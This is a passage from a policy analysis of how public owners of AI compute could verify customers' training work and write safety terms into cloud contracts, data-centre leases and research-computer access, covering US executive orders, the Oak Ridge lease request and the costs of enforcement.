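In this scheme a regulator makes the rules and the provider helps apply them. A public owner could take on the same roles by contract, without waiting for a regulator, because any provider can add conditions on AI development to its terms of service, as Heim and colleagues point out. Their evidence on what providers can see comes from privacy policies, public data and interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024. It is a good guide to ordinary practice at the time, but it does not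 show that a provider has ever verified a frontier developer's conduct.

### Finding out who the customer is

Providers already hold most of what a basic identity check needs, including names, official documents, bank details and the places from which users log in. A more thorough check identifies the company behind the account and who ultimately owns or controls that company. For customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest using the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to higher-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Few customers buy on that scale, so the provider can look closely at each one.

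Heim and colleagues call such checks likely feasible if the process is rigorous, because customers can falsify much of the basic information. For a public owner the more common difficulty would be an intermediary. No one needs an investigation to find out who OpenAI is. But the owner of the Oxagon campus would find only Nebius in its records, and would learn which developers rent from Nebius only if a flow-down clause required Nebius to check its customers and report the result. (Customers based abroad add difficulties of their own, since their owners are often harder to trace.)

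### Telling training from inference

Workload classification works because training and inference make different demands on the same chips. A model answering a question passes data through its parameters once for each piece of text it produces. Training adds a backward pass through the model, which works out how each parameter should change, and then an update that writes the changes into memory. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

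The differences show up in several kinds of data:

- **Size of the order.** Tens of thousands of chips on a very fast network suggest training, though a large inference service may also rent many chips.
- **Chip activity.** Training usually keeps chips busy at a constant level. Inference goes up and down with demand.
- **Traffic between machines.** Training chips exchange results in regular patterns.
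- **Traffic with the outside world.** A training run needs little contact with the internet while it lasts, but an inference service is constantly receiving questions and sending answers.

Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could use these signals for routine checks. The provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few configurations. It runs known jobs on that hardware, records the signals they produce, and uses the records to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into categories. It then asks each large customer to declare its workload, compares the declaration with the classifier's result, and follows up when the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. For a public owner, the declaration would be useful even with a mediocre classifier, because a contract can make a false declaration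 a breach.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier that separates AI training from other computing jobs without access to the customer's code, data or model. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of chip, and the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It was at least 99.4% accurate on every kind of chip it had not seen in development.

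That accuracy would still produce many false alarms on an ordinary cloud. In the test, the classifier recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. If a provider screened 1,000 jobs, 50 of them training, the classifier would flag 49 of those 50 and 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. The problem was much smaller in the experiment because most of the jobs were training. A provider can reduce it by screening only customers with thousands of chips and by questioning a flagged customer before cutting off service. Heim and colleagues had already warned that the 5% error rate of earlier classifiers might be too high if a mistake meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

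The largest machines in the test had eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Detection may well be easier at larger scale, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier performed best on jobs that used several chips at once, where traffic between the chips provided extra information. But no one has published a test at frontier scale.

The readings must also be genuine, which is a condition of Rahman and Tajdari's result. The operator runs the software that collects them on a managed platform, but the customer runs it on rented whole machines. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that current chips offer few readings that an outsider can trust without relying on that software.

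Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified a chip's workload from its electric current, without using software data. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data center chip of the same generation as the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did other work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A public owner that rents out whole machines could in principle fit such probes before handing them over. An owner that rents space to a tenant with its own machines would need the tenant's permission. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the method would probably require continuous monitoring on site. They tested only one chip, so it is not yet known whether the method works on other kinds.

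Customers can lower the detection rate by disguising training, though the disguise also slows the training. The detection rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was between 43% and 87% for the hardest previously unseen cases.

### Counting the operations

Classification shows what kind of job a customer is running, and compute accounting estimates how large it is. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the calculation needs four numbers:

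training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in use. It is always well below 100% in training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Take a customer that rents 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which is about the speed of an H100. It trains one model for 60 days at 35% utilization. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is

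50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 5,184,000 ≈ 9.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The provider's billing records include the number and type of chips and how long the customer rented them, but not the chips' utilization. The provider can therefore calculate only the maximum computation, by assuming that the chips ran at full speed throughout. Here the maximum is 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, nearly three times the real total. The customer exceeded a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP only if utilization was above 39%, so the provider cannot tell from billing records whether the customer did.

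Heim and colleagues call the first kind of figure theoretical and recommend refining it with empirical measurements. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips have carried out, and traffic to and from a chip's memory allows another estimate. Power draw also helps, though it does not rise in proportion to the work done. A landlord who sees only the electricity meter can estimate even less precisely, because the same power can supply different numbers of chips running at different speeds.

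Even experts' rough estimates depend heavily on the inputs. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for each chip, this gives 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so they must have assumed a slower chip or rounded generously. A contract that sets a threshold should also specify which peak chip speed to use.

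Current law sets several thresholds. The table shows how long the 50,000 chips, still at 35% utilization, would take to reach each one.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | EU: one of the signs that a model counts as "general-purpose" | About 1.6 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU: the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" | 6.6 days |
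| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California's 2025 law on frontier AI; also the US reporting rule of 2023, until the president rescinded it in January 2025 | 66 days |

The 60-day run uses about nine times the compute of the higher EU threshold and falls just short of the Californian one. In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. It can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose one, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

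Frontier developers routinely cross these thresholds. The 50,000 chips in the example are about 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and they pass 10<sup>25</sup> in a week. An owner that rents to OpenAI therefore learns little from hearing that OpenAI has crossed one. The count is more informative when it reveals that a customer nobody had thought of as a frontier developer has the compute to be one. The count misses models trained below the thresholds.

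The provider's count may also cover different things from the legal one. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must count the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is text or other material a model produces for use in training. Generating synthetic data is inference, and a classifier would label it as such, so a provider that counted only what looked like training would get too low a total. The total could also be too high if the customer used the chips for five separate models and the provider added up the computation for all of them.

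EU rules require developers to keep records of how they estimated their training compute. A public owner could ask for that estimate and compare it with the most compute its own machines could have supplied. An estimate above that ceiling would mean the developer had done part of the work on other machines.

### What usage data leaves out

The number of operations is a poor measure of danger. The European Commission describes training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Two runs of the same size on the same chips can look identical to the provider even if one customer trained on novels and the other on the genetic sequences of viruses. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently check which data a customer used, or which tests it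 ran, without seeing the customer's code or data directly.

Evaluations are even harder to observe than training. When a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities by asking it questions and scoring the answers, the provider sees only a small inference job among many larger ones. It can't see which model answered, whether the questions were difficult, or whether the developer left the worst results out of its report. A clause that requires testing before release would therefore need other evidence, such as a visit from outside testers or the technical methods described below.

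The provider also can't see other providers' machines. When a customer spreads its work among several clouds, as Anthropic does, a provider that supplies a tenth of the compute might have records of what looks like a modest training job but is part of a very large one. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate at which a customer computes as well as the total, because a high rate can reveal a large run before the total does, or when the run continues elsewhere. They also want providers to share information with each other in a form that protects customers' privacy, though they note that this might break antitrust law if the providers are competitors. A public owner could share its own records but could not make Google or Amazon do the same.

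These gaps also limit enforcement. Providers routinely close customers' accounts, and Heim and colleagues rate this sanction as highly feasible. Switching off a particular model is harder, because the provider would first have to find out which of the customer's jobs were running it. If a public owner learned from a government laboratory that one model was dangerous, it could shut down everything the customer ran on its machines. To stop only that model, it would need the customer's help or have to see the customer's code and data.

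### Sealing the owner out

Confidential computing further limits what the owner can see, and customers have good reason to ask for it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read it. The hardware for confidential computing sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the operator can't read. The hardware can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running inside. A customer can check this statement remotely before sending its model or data.

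Some services already work this way. Microsoft's Azure sells confidential inference and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model and its software, and Anthropic has published its own technical design, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

The owner can no longer read the customer's work, even by intruding. It still knows who the customer is, what chips and hours it sold, and how much power the machines draw, because all of this comes from its own operations. It would therefore still be able to account for the customer's compute use, at least by setting an upper limit. Classifying workloads could become less reliable if the owner lost readings from inside the chip and had to depend on power and network traffic.

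Confidential computing may be a good trade for a public owner, which would be giving up access that its contracts would probably forbid it to use anyway. Heim and colleagues see the technology as a way to keep governments from compelling a provider to hand over sensitive data, and that worry is greater when a government owns the provider. A US developer considering training on Saudi machines would want better protection for its model than a promise. A state that monitors its own customers may also face constitutional limits that don't bind a private company.

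The technology is only partly ready. Full protection across both the general-purpose processor and the AI chip exists only on the most recent platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on private training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers current versions better suited to limited checks on single chips than to whole frontier training runs. Its claim that they don't support several chips at once comes from an earlier paper and may already be out of date. Even if it is, older chips will stay in service for years.

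### Checking without reading

The same hardware could give the owner some of the evidence that usage data lacks. For a safety evaluation, the owner and the developer would first agree on a test program that both could inspect. The developer would load its encrypted model into a protected area, where the program would run. The hardware would then sign a statement that this program had tested a model with a particular digital fingerprint and produced a particular score. The owner would receive the statement, but not the model or the developer's data.

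Such a statement would be strong evidence that the test took place and that nobody had altered the result. If the developer later served the model from machines that also support attestation, the owner could compare fingerprints to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. The hardware could not show whether the test was a good one, because a model that passed a weak set of questions would also receive an authentic pass.

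The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried part of this. It ran confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). It is encouraging that a frontier developer was willing to take part, but one voluntary trial with a government laboratory is very different from requiring evaluations as a condition of sale.

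Training is harder to verify because it uses so many machines for so long. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to verify fine-tuning by recomputing only parts of the job. The cloud provider records fingerprints of the model's state at intervals while the job runs on ordinary hardware. Afterwards, a program in a protected area recomputes the selected parts and checks that they match. The method is meant to let customers check that the provider did the work they paid for. For a public owner to check a developer's work, the developer would have to record the fingerprints and the owner would have to choose which parts to recompute.

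Another proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would have each AI chip keep a low-level record of what it has computed. Software on the device would turn the record into a simple claim, for instance that a run stayed below an agreed size, and would pass on only that claim. Where software couldn't do this, an inspector could read the record in a controlled room under the developer's supervision and take away only what he or she remembered. The paper acknowledges unsolved problems, including how to be sure that the record covers all the computing that went into a model.

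## What safety terms could a public owner write, and have any been tried?

In January 2025 the US government planned to lease public land to AI developers on condition that they met security standards and let the government help evaluate their models. It dropped the plan six months later, before the Energy Department had invited any bids.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), in his last week in office. The order directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three suitable sites, if possible, where private companies could build a "frontier AI data center". It defined this as one that could be used, within a reasonable time, to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. The departments were to choose the winning bids by the end of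 June 2025, and the winners were to aim for full operation by the end of 2027. The winners would pay fair market value for the land and cover all other costs.

The winners could also own what they built. Google or Meta could have built its own data center on a federal site and filled it with its own chips, and it would still have had to accept safety terms because they came with the land. A cloud contract can't impose safety terms on a developer that runs its own data centers, because that developer doesn't need to sign one.

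### What the leases would have required

Section 4(h) of the order listed ten lease terms. Most concerned construction dates, costs, clean power and US-made chips, but four dealt with the AI work or access to the computing power.

The first of the four, (iv), required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. The standards had to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and that anyone could copy to obtain the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, were to choose the standards. A separate paragraph ordered regulations on protecting the hardware, with penalties for breaking them.

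Under (v), any company that owned or operated a frontier data center on a site had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, so that the institute could assess national-security and other significant risks through joint research and evaluations. The institute had signed voluntary agreements of this kind with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The order would have made such an agreement a condition of getting a site.

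Term (vii) required tenants to work with the government on regular assessments of the national security implications of models developed on federal sites. It also required them to offer the government access to those models on terms at least as good as market terms, so it was partly about procurement.

Term (viii) addressed competition by requiring tenants to draw up plans to offer computing they weren't using for frontier training to startups and small firms, on nondiscriminatory terms. This would have made each tenant a small cloud provider, and the government would have had to consider the tenant's customers too.

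The evaluation term had an unusually wide scope. It covered models that a company developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, or in the course of work performed there. "Ran" is the most important word, because it would open to evaluation any model that a developer used at the site to answer customers' questions, wherever the model was trained. A term limited to training at the site would not cover a developer that did all its training on other suppliers' machines. A developer could still get around the order's term by running only old or minor models on the public machines, but then it could not use those machines for its main product.

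The term's demands were much weaker. A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent, not an enforceable contract. The order didn't specify which tests a model must undergo, what result would be unacceptable, or whether a company had to wait for the results before releasing the model. It also set no penalty for refusing to cooperate, so the departments would have had to write one into each lease.

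Both departments could also have left terms out, because the order required them only to the extent that they were consistent with the departments' legal powers and, as appropriate, national defense, national security or the public interest. The evaluation term bound the companies "owning or operating" the data center, which might not be the ones training models there. The order allowed one company to own a facility and another to run it. If a construction firm had owned and operated a center and rented the machines to an AI developer, the firm would have signed the memorandum, and the developer would have had no obligation to the institute unless a flow-down clause passed the firm's obligations on to it.

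### How the terms disappeared

The Energy Department kept working on leases after the change of president in January 2025. In April, while Biden's order was still in force, its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) listed 16 possible sites and asked companies what they would want from a lease. The request kept the 2027 target for starting operations but presented the project as following from President Trump's order of January 23. The lease terms it suggested covered who would pay for construction, grid upgrades and liabilities. It also asked whether tenants might share computing with researchers. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

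On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which revokes Executive Order 14141 in Section 4. It opens federal land to data centers, speeds up environmental review and offers financial support to projects that commit at least $500 million. It contains no terms on testing models or protecting their weights.

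The White House complained publicly that the old order burdened developers with "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements", according to the National Law Review's *From Data Centers to Ideology* (2025). The complaint did not concern model evaluation, but Trump revoked the whole order, including its safety terms. A safety term may therefore be more likely to survive a change of government if it is kept in a separate document from more contested policies.

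The day after the new order, the Energy Department named four sites with a nuclear past: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a law firm's summary, lists proposal deadlines between November 2025 and the end of January 2026. It describes the land as offered "as is, where is", with the companies responsible for building, running and eventually removing everything on it.

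### What the department asked for at Oak Ridge

In *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), the U.S. Department of Energy offered about 245 acres at Oak Ridge for lease. The request set out general requirements for the lease, what a proposal had to contain and the factors that would decide the winner.

| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards chosen by NIST and the AI Safety Institute, which cover model weights | A plan that the applicant writes, for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks |
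| Model evaluation | A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No such term in the general requirements |
| Recurring reviews | The national-security implications of models | Security, and foreign influence over the companies involved |
| Spare computing | Plans to offer it to startups and small firms | Optional: the applicant may offer computing to the department or its researchers |
| Investors | Reporting, with limits on anyone the departments consider a risk | Majority US ownership and control, with changes reported within 15 business days |

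Security is still covered, but in a different form. The department reviews the security plan, expects to refine it with the winner and monitors it throughout the lease. If it finds a new risk, it can require changes to the plan, and it can end the lease over a serious risk that the tenant can't reduce enough. These powers are stronger than any enforcement mechanism section 4(h) spelled out. But the request doesn't mention model weights in this passage, and the security plan has little influence on who wins because it falls under the "project plan", one of the two least important of the five factors. The most important are what the government gets in return for the land and whether the applicant can pay for the project.

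The spare-computing term became optional. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, describes the same arrangement in Idaho, where applicants could discuss providing computational resources.

Oak Ridge's general requirements include nothing like the evaluation term. The department instead asked applicants to plan for site security, company ownership and power supply. A signed lease could contain more than the general requirements, because the request includes a list of possible mandatory clauses and a draft lease, and the parties negotiate the final text.

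A landlord with these rights could still bring safety terms back. At Oak Ridge, the tenant can't sublet without the department's written approval, which the department can refuse for "any justifiable reason". The department also asks applicants who will use the data center. If a property developer leases the site and wants to sublet to an AI company, the department could require the AI company to sign an evaluation agreement before approving the sublease. The department hasn't announced any such policy, and a tenant would have good reason to contest one introduced after it signed.

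This matters at Savannah River, where in July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, chose Amentum to negotiate a lease. The agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, which would start with natural gas and move to nuclear power. Amentum is an engineering and government-services contractor and does not develop frontier models, so whoever trains models at Savannah River will probably be its customer, as developers would be Nebius's customers at Oxagon.

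Amentum has been selected, but any lease still depends on negotiations, permits and "safety and security evaluations", according to the announcement. The announcement doesn't define these evaluations, but on a site with a long history of nuclear production, they more likely concern the land and buildings than AI models.

### Conditions on public research computers

Governments already decide who may use publicly funded supercomputers, and on what conditions. Davies and Vipra divide public compute into general-purpose machines, machines built for AI, networks of smaller facilities, and subsidies for buying from commercial providers. EuroHPC's supercomputers are general-purpose machines, while the UK's AI Research Resource and the US National AI Research Resource are built for AI. Davies and Vipra consider the machines built for AI effective for supporting AI research, including safety research.

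EuroHPC's AI Factories program gives European startups and small firms free time on its machines. Applicants describe their project and the computing it needs, and those requesting up to about 50,000 chip-hours can use a faster procedure. On chips like the H100, running at 35% of peak speed, 50,000 hours come to 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is below the 10<sup>23</sup> at which the EU begins to treat a model as possibly general-purpose, so most users of the faster procedure could not train a dangerous frontier model from scratch.

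The US National Science Foundation has run the National AI Research Resource as a pilot since January 2024, giving US researchers and teachers access to federal machines and donated commercial services. Its first call for projects favored work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but that preference does not require anyone to test a model. The UK's resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. When the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, it promised the institute priority access. Like the US preference, this promotes safety by choosing who uses the machines.

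CalCompute, the fourth of these programs, has not been built yet. California's 2025 law on frontier AI created a group to design a public computing cluster that would support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, and gave the group until January 1, 2027 to report. Because the rules for users are still unwritten, safety terms would be easier to add to CalCompute than to the other three programs.

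Existing programs generally screen applicants for eligibility, project quality and whether the project will run on the machine, and sometimes for research ethics. None is known to require users to submit finished models for testing. This is reasonable at their present scale.

| System | Largest machine | Time for the whole machine to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | JUPITER, about 24,000 chips | About 4.5 months |
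| UK AI Research Resource | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips | About 20 months |
| US National AI Research Resource | No single machine | Depends on the allocation |
| CalCompute | Not built | None |

The table uses a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for the H100 and for the chips in JUPITER and Isambard-AI, because they are of the same generation. The 4.5-month figure applies only if every other user stops work. OpenAI had about 70 times as many H100-equivalents as JUPITER at the end of 2025. Donated computing is also modest. Microsoft pledged $20 million of credits to the US pilot, which would buy 10 million chip-hours at an illustrative $2 each. The run of 60,000 chips for 90 days that Heim and colleagues describe would take about 130 million.

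The gap could close in Europe. JUPITER alone could reach the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold for systemic risk in two weeks, and the EU plans "gigafactories" of around 100,000 advanced chips each, built with private partners. Such a site could reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about a month. Access rules written for academic projects would suit it poorly, and safety terms would be far easier to add before the partners sign than afterwards. Davies and Vipra already recommend that governments require environmental commitments from the users of public compute, so the idea of binding users as well as suppliers is familiar in this field.

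### Which models the terms should cover

Any contract with safety terms needs a definition of the models they apply to. A drafter has three options.

A *site rule* covers only work done on the owner's machines. The owner can check some of that work from its own records, but a customer can avoid the rule by doing the work elsewhere. A *contact rule* covers every model that the customer develops, changes, runs or stores on the owner's machines, even if most of the work on that model is done elsewhere. Biden's order used this approach. A *company rule* covers all the customer's frontier models, including those that never touch the owner's machines. It is the broadest rule and the hardest for a customer to accept, since an owner supplying a tenth of the customer's computing would be setting conditions for all of it.

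The contact rule seems the best compromise for a supplier with a modest share. The owner can apply much of it without seeing other suppliers' machines, because the owner or a testing body can test a model once it is on the public machines, wherever the customer trained it. But the owner could not verify promises about training at another company's site, such as a promise to train only in secure buildings.

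The definition also needs a minimum size, or a student's small model would need the same tests as a frontier one. A compute threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is easy to state and can be partly checked, but a fixed figure will go out of date over a lease of ten years or more. Biden's order avoided a number by referring to the state of the art at the time. A contract could use both, with a threshold that an outside body updates each year and a clause that also covers any model with comparable abilities.

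### A model schedule of terms

The table lists six terms that a public owner could attach to a sale. No public owner has adopted this schedule, and its deadlines are illustrative.

| Term | What the customer agrees to | Who checks | Evidence | Remedy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect model weights to a named standard | The owner for its own buildings and machines, and an outside assessor for the rest | Assessor's report, including staged break-in attempts | Time to fix the fault, then no storage of frontier weights with the owner | The owner's machines |
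| Testing before release | Give a testing body access to each new frontier model 30 days before release | A government institute or an independent laboratory | The tester's report, tied to a fingerprint of the model | The owner refuses to run the model, and a claim for breach if the customer releases it early elsewhere | Follows the model |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The owner and the testing body | The report, compared with the owner's logs and outside information | A penalty for concealment or delay, none for reporting | Follows the model |
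| Embedded evaluators | Admit independent evaluators to the company's offices, documents and internal tests | The evaluators | What they see and record | Refusal of access counts as a serious breach | Follows the developer |
| Audit | Open its records to an auditor once a year | An independent auditor | Contracts, invoices, job records, test reports | A deadline for corrections, then no new capacity | Follows the developer |
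| Suspension | Accept that the owner may restrict service in stages | An independent panel | Findings under the other five terms | Restriction, then termination | The owner's machines |

Only the security and suspension terms are limited to the owner's facilities. The other four apply to a model or a company, which can move elsewhere. Evidence of compliance with those four comes mostly from people and documents, so even a landlord that can observe little beyond electricity use could include them. Biden's order would have put the federal government in that position, and it relied on the AI Safety Institute to do the evaluations.

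The owner of a managed cloud shares responsibility for security with the customer. The contract should specify each side's duties, because after a theft each will blame the other.

It should also name an outside standard instead of listing measures that will soon be obsolete. The research organization RAND published one possible scale in 2024, with five levels of protection for model weights, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Both US precedents allowed security requirements to change. Biden's order had the AI Safety Institute continue to develop security guidelines, and the Oak Ridge request lets the department require changes to the security plan.

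A security term protects only the copy on the owner's machines, which is its main weakness. If a customer keeps the same weights on four clouds, a thief will choose the least protected one. An owner could require the customer to meet the same standard on every cloud and accept an outside assessor's certificate as proof, but the owner would then rely completely on the assessor.

**Testing before release.** The customer promises a testing body working access to the model for a fixed period. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems, and sends a report. A sovereign fund probably lacks staff who can do this, so the contract has to name someone who can.

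The drafter must decide whether the customer must only wait for the report or also act on it. A waiting rule is simple to check because the contract can specify when the tester gets access and the earliest release date. A rule that forbids release after a bad result needs an agreed definition of a bad result, and for many risks the tests are too immature to support one. A middle option is to require the customer to publish its response to each serious finding, or at least send it to the tester, before release.

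Timing is the other difficulty. A company may use a new model internally for months before it sells access, and a thief could steal it during that time. If the 30 days run only from the planned release, the tester may first see the model long after the company's own systems have come to depend on it. The clause could instead take effect when training ends, or when the company first lets the model act on its internal systems without a person approving each step.

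The customer could also submit one version of a model for testing and release another. On its own machines, the owner can detect this by checking the running model against a fingerprint of the tested weights, if the machines support attestation. On other suppliers' machines, the owner must rely on the customer's word unless those suppliers also support attestation and the customer agrees to share the result.

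A contract that requires incident reports has to define an incident narrowly enough for the reports to be useful. The definition might cover theft of model weights, damage caused by a model acting outside the limits its developer set, and use of the model in a serious attack. California's law already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A public owner could ask for a copy of that report, which would add little work for developers the law already covers.

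This is the hardest of the six terms to verify, because the owner has nothing to check if nobody reports an incident. The owner's logs may show a large unexplained transfer of data from its own machines, but not from another company's. Journalists, employees or victims may reveal other incidents, as the Guardian's sources did in Microsoft's case. Because the owner relies on customers to report incidents, the penalty should be for concealing them. A customer that could lose its computing by reporting an incident would have a reason to describe it as something else.

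An **embedded evaluator** works inside the developer for months at a time, reading internal documents, attending meetings and watching tests being run. The evaluator would therefore see how the company tests its models, which a provider can't learn from usage data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long similarly stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. The commission's inspectors have legal authority, though, while a computing supplier would have to rely on its contract for access.

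A developer's agreement could depend on who employs the evaluators. A US company is unlikely to open its offices to staff of the Saudi state, and the US government would probably object too. A foreign owner could have an independent body employ the evaluators and tell the owner only whether the developer is complying and, if not, which term it has broken. Evaluators who work beside the same people every day may also come to share their views, so the body should rotate them.

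A public owner could require an audit of whether the customer has kept its promises over the past year, including promises about work on other suppliers' machines. The auditor can use the customer's invoices to count all of its computing, which the owner can't do alone.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At the 35% utilization in the earlier example, invoices for 50,000 H100-class chips over 60 days would fit that claim. If the developer's suppliers together billed for 150,000 chips in that period, the reported run accounts for only a third of the capacity. The rest may have gone to ordinary uses, such as experiments or answering users, but the auditor can ask for job records that show it. For a self-hosted developer, the auditor would have to use chip purchase records and electricity bills instead of cloud invoices.

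Audits review past conduct, so they can't stop a release, but they make it riskier for a customer to give false answers under the other terms. The owner should choose the auditor, either directly or from a list the customer has agreed to, and the customer can pay.

**Suspension.** The contract should set out the steps that follow a breach, in order. The owner first gives the customer notice and time to fix the problem. If the customer doesn't fix it, the owner refuses it additional capacity, then stops the model or service concerned, and closes the account only as a last resort. An emergency clause could let the owner act at once, for example if it finds someone copying a model's weights off its machines, and require a panel to review the decision within 72 hours.

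A landlord's remedies are blunter. Under the Oak Ridge terms, a tenant whose lease ends early must remove its buildings and restore the land at its own cost, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings without paying. Losing a data center that cost billions of dollars would be far out of proportion to filing an incident report late. A data center lease would need smaller penalties, such as higher rent, a deposit that the tenant can lose, or a ban on expanding the site.

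Where possible, the stages should distinguish training from inference. Hospitals, schools and businesses may depend on a model that the developer runs on the owner's machines, and cutting it off would hurt them while the developer carried on training elsewhere. An owner with a managed platform could stop new training and leave existing services running, as Microsoft left other subscriptions running in 2025. An owner that rents out whole machines could do this only if the developer kept training and inference on separate machines, so the contract would have to require that from the start.

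## Would a developer accept the terms, and would the owner enforce them?

A developer has reason to sign a contract with safety terms if complying costs less than getting the same compute elsewhere. After signing, it has reason to comply only if it expects the owner to notice a breach and act on it. Suspending a customer is expensive for the owner, who loses the revenue and is left with idle chips.

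### The bargain in numbers

The developer's alternative is to leave, which has three costs:

switching cost = extra price elsewhere + cost of delay + cost of re-engineering

The extra price is whatever a rival supplier charges above the public owner's rate. Delay matters because a developer that waits for chips releases its next model later. Re-engineering means moving data and adapting code to another supplier's machines. It takes little effort when both suppliers rent out Nvidia chips and more when they don't. Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's own AI chips, according to The Decoder. Code tuned for those chips needs work before it runs well on others.

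The developer weighs this against the cost of complying, which includes staff, assessors' fees, and any time a finished model is held back for outside tests. It will also worry about risks that are harder to price, such as an evaluator leaking the developer's methods.

The owner's loss from a suspension is the revenue it misses while the chips stand idle, plus any discount it must offer the next customer. (It saves some electricity, which the figures below ignore.)

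As an illustration, a developer wants to rent 50,000 H100-class chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour, which comes to $876 million, or $73 million a month. Each month's delay to a new model costs it $50 million. The safety terms delay two releases by a month each and require $15 million of staff and audits, so complying costs $115 million.

| | Scarce compute | Plentiful compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price per chip-hour | $2.40 | $2.00 |
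| Extra price over the year | $175 million | None |
| Wait for the rival's chips | 3 months, $150 million | 2 weeks, $25 million |
| Re-engineering | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Developer's cost of switching** | **$345 million** | **$45 million** |
| Developer's cost of complying | $115 million | $115 million |
| Time the owner needs to find a new customer | 1 month | 9 months |
| Price the new customer pays | $2.00 | $1.50 |
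| **Owner's loss if it suspends at the start of the year** | **$73 million** | **$712 million** |

When compute is scarce, the developer accepts the terms because leaving would cost three times as much as complying, and the owner can enforce them by threatening suspension, which would cost it only a month's revenue.

When compute is plentiful, the developer refuses the terms because leaving is $70 million cheaper. The owner could close that gap with a discount of 16 cents per chip-hour, or 8%, in effect paying for the safety terms. A sovereign fund might consider that a fair price. But the owner could then hardly afford to enforce the contract, because suspending the developer would cost the owner more than 80% of a year's revenue.

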